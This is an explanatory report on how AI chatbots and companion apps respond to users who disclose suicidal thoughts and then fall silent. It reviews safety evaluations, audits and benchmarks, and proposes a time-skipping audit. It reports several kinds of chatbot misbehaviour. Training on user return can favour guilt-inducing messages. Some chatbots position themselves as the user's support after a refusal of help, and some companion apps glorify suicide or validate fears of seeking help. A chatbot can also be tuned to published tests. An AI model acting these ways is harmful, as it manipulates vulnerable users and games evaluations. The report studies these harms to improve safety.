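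These methods work well for Nadia's message at 1:12, because a clinician can read it next to three possible replies and pick the best. At 1:45 neither she nor the companion has written anything new, so the clinician has no replies to compare.

A developer could add a choice between writing again and waiting, but would then need to know which was right. Waiting did no harm if Nadia had fallen asleep but may have led to her death if she was lying injured, and the company rarely finds out which happened. Even with perfect records, it would learn slowly, because at the invented rate used earlier, 100,000 disclosures would include only 100 suicide attempts. It still wouldn't know which of those attempts a message could have prevented.

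Whether Nadia comes back to the app is much easier to measure, so it is tempting to use as a training reward, but doing so is dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain check-in brings back 20 of every 100 silent users and a guilt-inducing message brings back 35. Training that rewards returns will favour the guilt-inducing message, even if nobody at the company wants that. Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues suggest that such pressure does keep people typing. The same reward would also count a user who called 988 and never opened the app again as a failure.

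Simulated users avoid some of these problems. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model that practised on simulated psychiatric encounters. The researchers then had 32 psychiatrists play patients, without telling them whether they were talking to the trained model or the original. They recorded that the trained model followed 82.0% of a checklist for good communication, more than the original did. Practice on simulated people can therefore improve how a model treats real ones, although the real people in this study were psychiatrists playing patients.

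When a simulated user goes silent, the developer has to decide why. If most of the simulated silences are emergencies, the model will learn to respond to a user who has fallen asleep as if they were dying.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic train and measure crisis replies

For an October 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI worked with mental health experts to teach the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards professional care. It also began moving sensitive conversations to safer models and suggesting breaks during long sessions. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* reports that more than 170 experts took part and that replies falling short of the desired behaviour dropped by 65 to 80%.

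OpenAI uses other language models to grade the replies. Its main score, "not_unsafe", is the share of replies that don't break the relevant policy. Between the August and October versions, the score rose from 0.874 to 0.933 on a test set about self-harm intent, and from 0.273 to 0.926 on a new set about mental health. OpenAI cautions that these error rates don't represent average use. The score is also a fairly weak test, since a reply can obey the policy without helping anyone. More recently, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, including some where the danger becomes clear only from the context.

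Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by reinforcement learning that draws on human preferences and expert guidance. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports two main tests on suicide and self-harm. In the first, the model answers one risky message at a time, and 99.30% of its answers were harmless. In the second, policy experts describe a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation.

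Fable 5.1 passed 60% of those conversations, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points, when it ran without a system prompt (standing instructions that a company attaches to every conversation). With the prompt that Anthropic uses on its own site, claude.ai, it passed 94%. Anthropic tests without the prompt to see the model's underlying tendencies. A firm that builds a companion app on the model also gets it without that prompt, so it can't rely on the 94% and has to write and test its own safety instructions.

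Anthropic's experts found that Fable 5.1 asked more directly about suicidal thoughts than its predecessor. But it sometimes validated a user's fears about seeking help, and mildly amplified bad experiences with crisis services. If Nadia read a reply like that just before putting down her phone, it could do harm that even a good check-in couldn't fully undo.

A newer model may also be worse at this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported some regressions in how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 discussed suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by changing the claude.ai prompt. In an outside review, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula complains that Anthropic disclosed its safety regressions quietly beneath a reassuring headline, and notes comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Anthropic has since released two more versions, the latest announced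 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so even the September figures are for a model it has replaced.

### Work for the model, the software and people

Ordinary software can detect that Nadia hasn't written and send the model a short note saying that she disclosed suicidal thoughts 31 minutes ago, agreed to check-ins and has received none yet. The model can then draft a response to the note, and clinicians can grade it like any other reply. They should judge whether the draft is kind, honest and undemanding, and ignore whether she came back.

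The model's other two jobs are to judge how serious the disclosure is and to ask for consent, both before the user goes silent. Existing training methods suit both. For instance, graders could prefer a first reply that tells Nadia what will happen if she stops writing.

Timers and message caps belong in ordinary code, as in Yang's design. A model told to send at most three check-ins will probably follow the instruction, but code can enforce the limit every time. The model can still send fewer messages than the code allows.

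People should decide whether to send an alert, as trained reviewers at OpenAI do for Trusted Contact. The model's estimate of severity can put the most urgent conversations at the top of the reviewers' list, but a person should normally read a conversation before an alert goes out.

This arrangement can fail where one part hands over to the next. The model might rate Nadia's message correctly and the software might queue it correctly, but then nobody opens the queue until morning. Each part would pass its own test, so a company has to test the whole service as well as the model.

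### When a user keeps refusing help

The October 2026 audit by Nepal and colleagues covers more of the conversation after the referral than most tests do. The researchers ran 150 scripted conversations with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies, 2,550 in all. The simulated user began by disclosing a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, or an intent to act. Each time the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times, with lines such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." Then the user asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

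Almost every chatbot started well, as the first section described, but they differed greatly after that. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending outside help through an average of 0.01 refusals, meaning that it nearly always stopped at the first. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In 53.6% of all conversations, the chatbot recommended help again after the subject changed.

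The table shows six of the chatbots. The first two columns of figures are shares of conversations, and the last two are shares of replies.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Referred again after the subject changed | Asked about safety after a refusal | Asked about safety after the subject changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 89.3% | 97.0% | 90.7% |
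| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 38.2% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 34.0% | 98.4% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 1.3% | 83.5% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 76.0% | 100.0% | 22.7% |

Persistence alone is a poor measure of quality. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its recommendation but rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 asked every time. It dropped its recommendation almost immediately but returned to it in three-quarters of conversations. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be.

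In the same study, only 173 of 8,818 replies urging outside help (2.0%) asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. This is probably the most useful result for a developer. Repeating the same phone number doesn't help a user who fears the police or the cost, or who has nowhere private to make a call.

Chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support (a correlation of −0.80, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly reversed). In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 answered the first refusal with "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere."

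Chatbots persisted slightly more when the disclosure was more severe. After a statement of intent, they persisted through 1.26 more refusals than after a wish to be dead. They also raised outside help again later much more often, in 68.4% of conversations compared with 40.0%. In all five pairs of chatbot versions tested, the newer version persisted less, and in both OpenAI pairs average persistence fell by about half.

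These results come from a standard script that used the same refusals in every conversation and gave the user no age or history. The researchers also tested the models without the instructions that consumer apps may add. The software that scored the replies counted doubtful cases and even passing mentions of 988 as recommendations, so the persistence figures are more likely to be too high than too low.

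### Why refusal is different from silence

A user who refuses help is awake and able to type, so the chatbot can ask why, suggest someone else, or notice that the refusals are getting shorter. When Nadia goes silent, the chatbot can't tell whether she is awake or able to type, and it has no replies to respond to.

Persistence also affects the two users differently. Ten recommendations in a conversation would mildly annoy a reader, while ten unanswered notifications during the night would be harassment. A companion trained to do well in the refusal audit would be a bad product if its developer let it apply the same persistence to check-ins. Conversely, a companion that has learned to accept the first "no" might mistakenly treat silence after a reported attempt as another refusal.

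The change of subject is closer to Nadia's return on Thursday, when she asked about her boiler, but no time passes in the script. The measure also counts any new recommendation in the replies that follow, so a companion that brings the matter up once scores the same as one that does it every time. GPT-5.6 Luna asked about safety in 90.7% of its replies after the subject changed, so a user who asked how people told the time before clocks would usually have been asked about their safety too. That may be right for someone who has just said they will die today, but it would be far too much for Nadia two days later.

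### Companion apps at two stages of a crisis

Nepal and colleagues tested only general chatbots. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) also tested dedicated companion apps in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Most of them work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency. The team used the public versions of Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants, and kept 960 conversations of 20 turns each. A language model played six people in Singapore, including teenagers and an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it.

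A second model, GPT-5.4, marked harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, such as glorifying suicide, confirming hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care. Liao and colleagues classed conversations with five or more marks as high-intensity harm. These made up 76.7% of conversations with Replika and 85.0% to 92.5% of those with the Character.AI characters, among which the one presented as a therapist did worst. The rate was 82.5% for Grok 4.3, 35.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5.

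When the user was thinking about suicide but not planning it, the companion apps scored 5.4% for crisis referrals and the general assistants scored 82.9%. Nadia's invented companion, which gave her the 988 number within seconds, behaved more like the general assistants than the companion apps. The personas lived in Singapore, so the result doesn't show whether these apps give Californian users the referrals that California law requires.

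The apps responded worse as the danger rose. The Character.AI characters fully recognised the risk in 61.7% to 88.3% of conversations about suicidal thoughts, but in only 16.7% to 28.3% of those about a plan. Replika's average number of harmful behaviours per conversation rose from 6.0 to 18.0. A company that relied on the companion character to detect a crisis and start the timer could miss the users in most danger, so separate software should do the detecting. Recognising the risk isn't enough to prevent harm, since Grok recognised it in 85.0% of conversations and still had one of the highest rates of harm.

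Six experts reviewed the definitions of harmful behaviour but did not check how GPT-5.4, the judge, scored the actual replies. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.4 and one of the tested products. Liao and colleagues also warn that the judge may simply react more strongly to explicit talk of a plan. Judging errors cannot easily explain the wide gap between the best and worst products, but they make the exact percentages less reliable.

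The study did not cover users who disappear, because every conversation ran to a fixed length and the researchers kept only completed ones. They also excluded suicide attempts in progress, reasoning that these need emergency care beyond any chatbot's scope. A chatbot can't provide that care, but a company still has to decide what its software does when someone reports an attempt in progress.

### What VERA-MH and mPACT measure

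Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026), in *VERA-MH*, present a free, automated test that developers can run before releasing a chatbot. Most of them work for Spring Health, a mental health company. They wrote 100 personas with clinicians: 30 at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. A language model plays each persona twice, for up to 30 turns. Another model then works through up to 35 questions about the conversation and rates the chatbot on five points:

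- whether it detects possible risk;
- whether it asks questions to confirm the risk;
- whether it guides the user to human care;
- whether it is supportive;
- whether it respects the limits of what an AI should do.

In a separate study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Belli and colleagues compared clinicians' ratings with the judging model's ratings of the same conversations. They reported agreement of at least 0.77, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Clinicians agreed with one another about as well.

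To make the simulated users in VERA-MH more realistic, the developers told them to leave once they expected nothing more of use from the chatbot. Many left in apparent frustration, but the test ends when a user leaves. It scores only the chatbot's text and deliberately excludes timers, pop-ups and any handover to a person. It also treats each conversation separately, so it can't examine what a companion remembers in a later one. These choices let a developer test a model on its own, but they exclude most of what a companion needs to respond to a user's silence.

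mPACT, a test by the Seattle company Mpathic, relies more on people. According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, 50 licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and Mpathic tried them on six models. Trained clinicians rate the replies themselves, according to the company's press release on WBOC. The models did fairly well when the risk was explicit and worse when it was subtle or emerged slowly. GeekWire reports that they generally avoided harm but fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a real crisis. AI labs pay Mpathic for advice on these very problems, so it has a commercial interest in finding them. Its point about subtle signs still matters for silence, because a companion that misses an indirect disclosure will never start a timer.

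*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) goes beyond the wording of replies and counts suicides and therapy dropouts among simulated patients. On both outcomes, the AI therapists did not differ significantly from one another or from a booklet used for comparison. Whether a simulated patient dies depends on the simulation's assumptions, so a company can't use these totals to predict how many real users would die by suicide.

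No published test seems to let hours pass after a crisis disclosure, withhold the user's next message, and score what the whole service does.

### An audit that moves the clock forward

Such a test could begin where VERA-MH stops, when the simulated user walks away. The tester would need a private copy of the app, with its scheduler, notifications and alert queue, and a clock that can jump ahead. Each run would have five steps:

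1. The simulated user settles the question of consent. She has never been asked, has agreed to check-ins, has agreed to check-ins and named a trusted contact, or has refused all contact.
2. She writes about an ordinary bad day, suicidal thoughts, an intent to die that night with the means to do it, or an attempt in progress.
3. She leaves a question unanswered, says goodnight, or breaks off after a message that makes no sense.
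4. The tester moves the clock to five minutes, 31 minutes, the next morning, three days and eight days after her last message, and records everything the service sends to anyone.
5. She comes back with a harmless request, comes back and explains that she fell asleep, or never returns.

The first three steps give 48 combinations. Running each one 12 times, four times for each ending, makes 576 runs per companion. Belli and colleagues estimate that VERA-MH costs about $220 for 200 conversations. At that price, this audit would cost about $630, plus the time of any people who take part, so cost shouldn't be a reason to skip it.

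The tester would first score whether the check-ins came on time, stayed within the cap, kept the disclosure off the lock screen and demanded nothing of the user. For alerts, the tester would check whether they reached the person the user had chosen and nobody else, how long they took, and whether they revealed more than the company had said they would. When the user returns, the service should cancel its remaining check-ins and tell anyone it has already alerted that she has written. The companion should mention the disclosure once and help with her request.

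Experts won't agree on the right answer for every combination, and may well disagree about a user who states an intent to die and has named no contact. Where they disagree, the tester can check whether the service did what the company had told the user it would do. Other actions are failures under any sensible policy, such as sending a check-in to a user who refused them, alerting a contact the user has removed, or telling the user that help is coming when nobody has sent any.

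Simulated cases can't show how quickly human reviewers act if the reviewers know the cases are drills. A company could add a few unannounced drills to the real queue each week, including at night and on weekends. Each would take a few minutes of reviewers' time that a real user might need, so the number has to stay small. Any alert from a drill should go to a test phone, and no drill should reach an emergency service.

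Outside auditors usually can't simulate the passage of time on a company's system, but they can open ordinary accounts and wait, as Common Sense Media's testers did for parental alerts. An eight-day run is slow, but auditors can run many accounts at once. They would have to warn the company beforehand if it might send real help. They would also have to keep some of their scripts secret. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could tune a chatbot to their published personas, and the same would happen with published scripts.

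### False alarms and missed emergencies

An audit should report missed emergencies and false alarms separately. A missed emergency might be, for example, a reported attempt that no person looks at within the time the company has set. A single score can hide either kind of mistake, because a service could avoid every false alarm by never sending an alert, or every missed emergency by sending one for every user.

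Auditors also need to work out what the false alarm rate would mean in ordinary use, where emergencies are far rarer than in an audit. A service that raised an alert for 95% of users in danger and for 2% of everyone else would do very well in a test. But if 100 of every 100,000 users were in danger, the invented rate used earlier, only about one in 22 of its alerts would be right.

The audit includes 144 runs with an attempt in progress, which is too few to rule out rare missed emergencies. Even if the service handled all 144 correctly, its true failure rate could still be around 2%. When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of runs gives a rough upper limit for the true rate, with 95% confidence. A company that receives thousands of such messages a year would want many more runs of these cases, even if it tested the milder ones less often.

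### Checking the live service

Once real people use the service, the company should keep a log that shows, for each crisis disclosure, the time, the model version, the severity rating, the consent in force, who reviewed the case and when, and whether each check-in reached the user's phone. The log should also record any silence the service caused, such as a blank reply. In the audit by Nepal and colleagues, 351 of the 407 blank replies came from one chatbot, GLM 5.3, when it hit its output limit, which also counts hidden reasoning. The log doesn't need to include the text of the messages, and the company should delete the log after a stated period.

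988 centres review every involuntary dispatch, and a companion company should do the same for every alert, every complaint, and every death or serious injury it learns of. These reviews will teach it more about false alarms than about missed emergencies, since nobody may tell the company that a silent user came to harm. It should also have clinicians read a random sample of conversations in which a user disclosed a crisis, went silent and got no response. Because strangers will be reading very private messages, the company should sample only from users who have agreed. The reviewers should not report to the team responsible for growth.

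The company should publish its results as rates. A count of 300 alerts means little unless readers also know how many users disclosed a crisis, how serious the disclosures were, and how many of those users went silent. The most useful figures on alerts would be the typical delay, the delay for the slowest tenth, and the share that contacts later reported as unnecessary. The company should break the figures down by model version and repeat the simulated audit before each release, since an update can unintentionally change how a companion behaves in a crisis.

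A company could also test whether its check-ins help. With ethical oversight, it could randomly assign users who have agreed to check-ins to receive the first one after half an hour or the next morning. Two weeks later, it could ask them whether the messages were welcome and whether they had talked to anyone about their suicidal thoughts. Users who had died or left for good wouldn't answer, so the survey couldn't measure deaths. But the answers would give developers a better training signal than whether users opened the app again.
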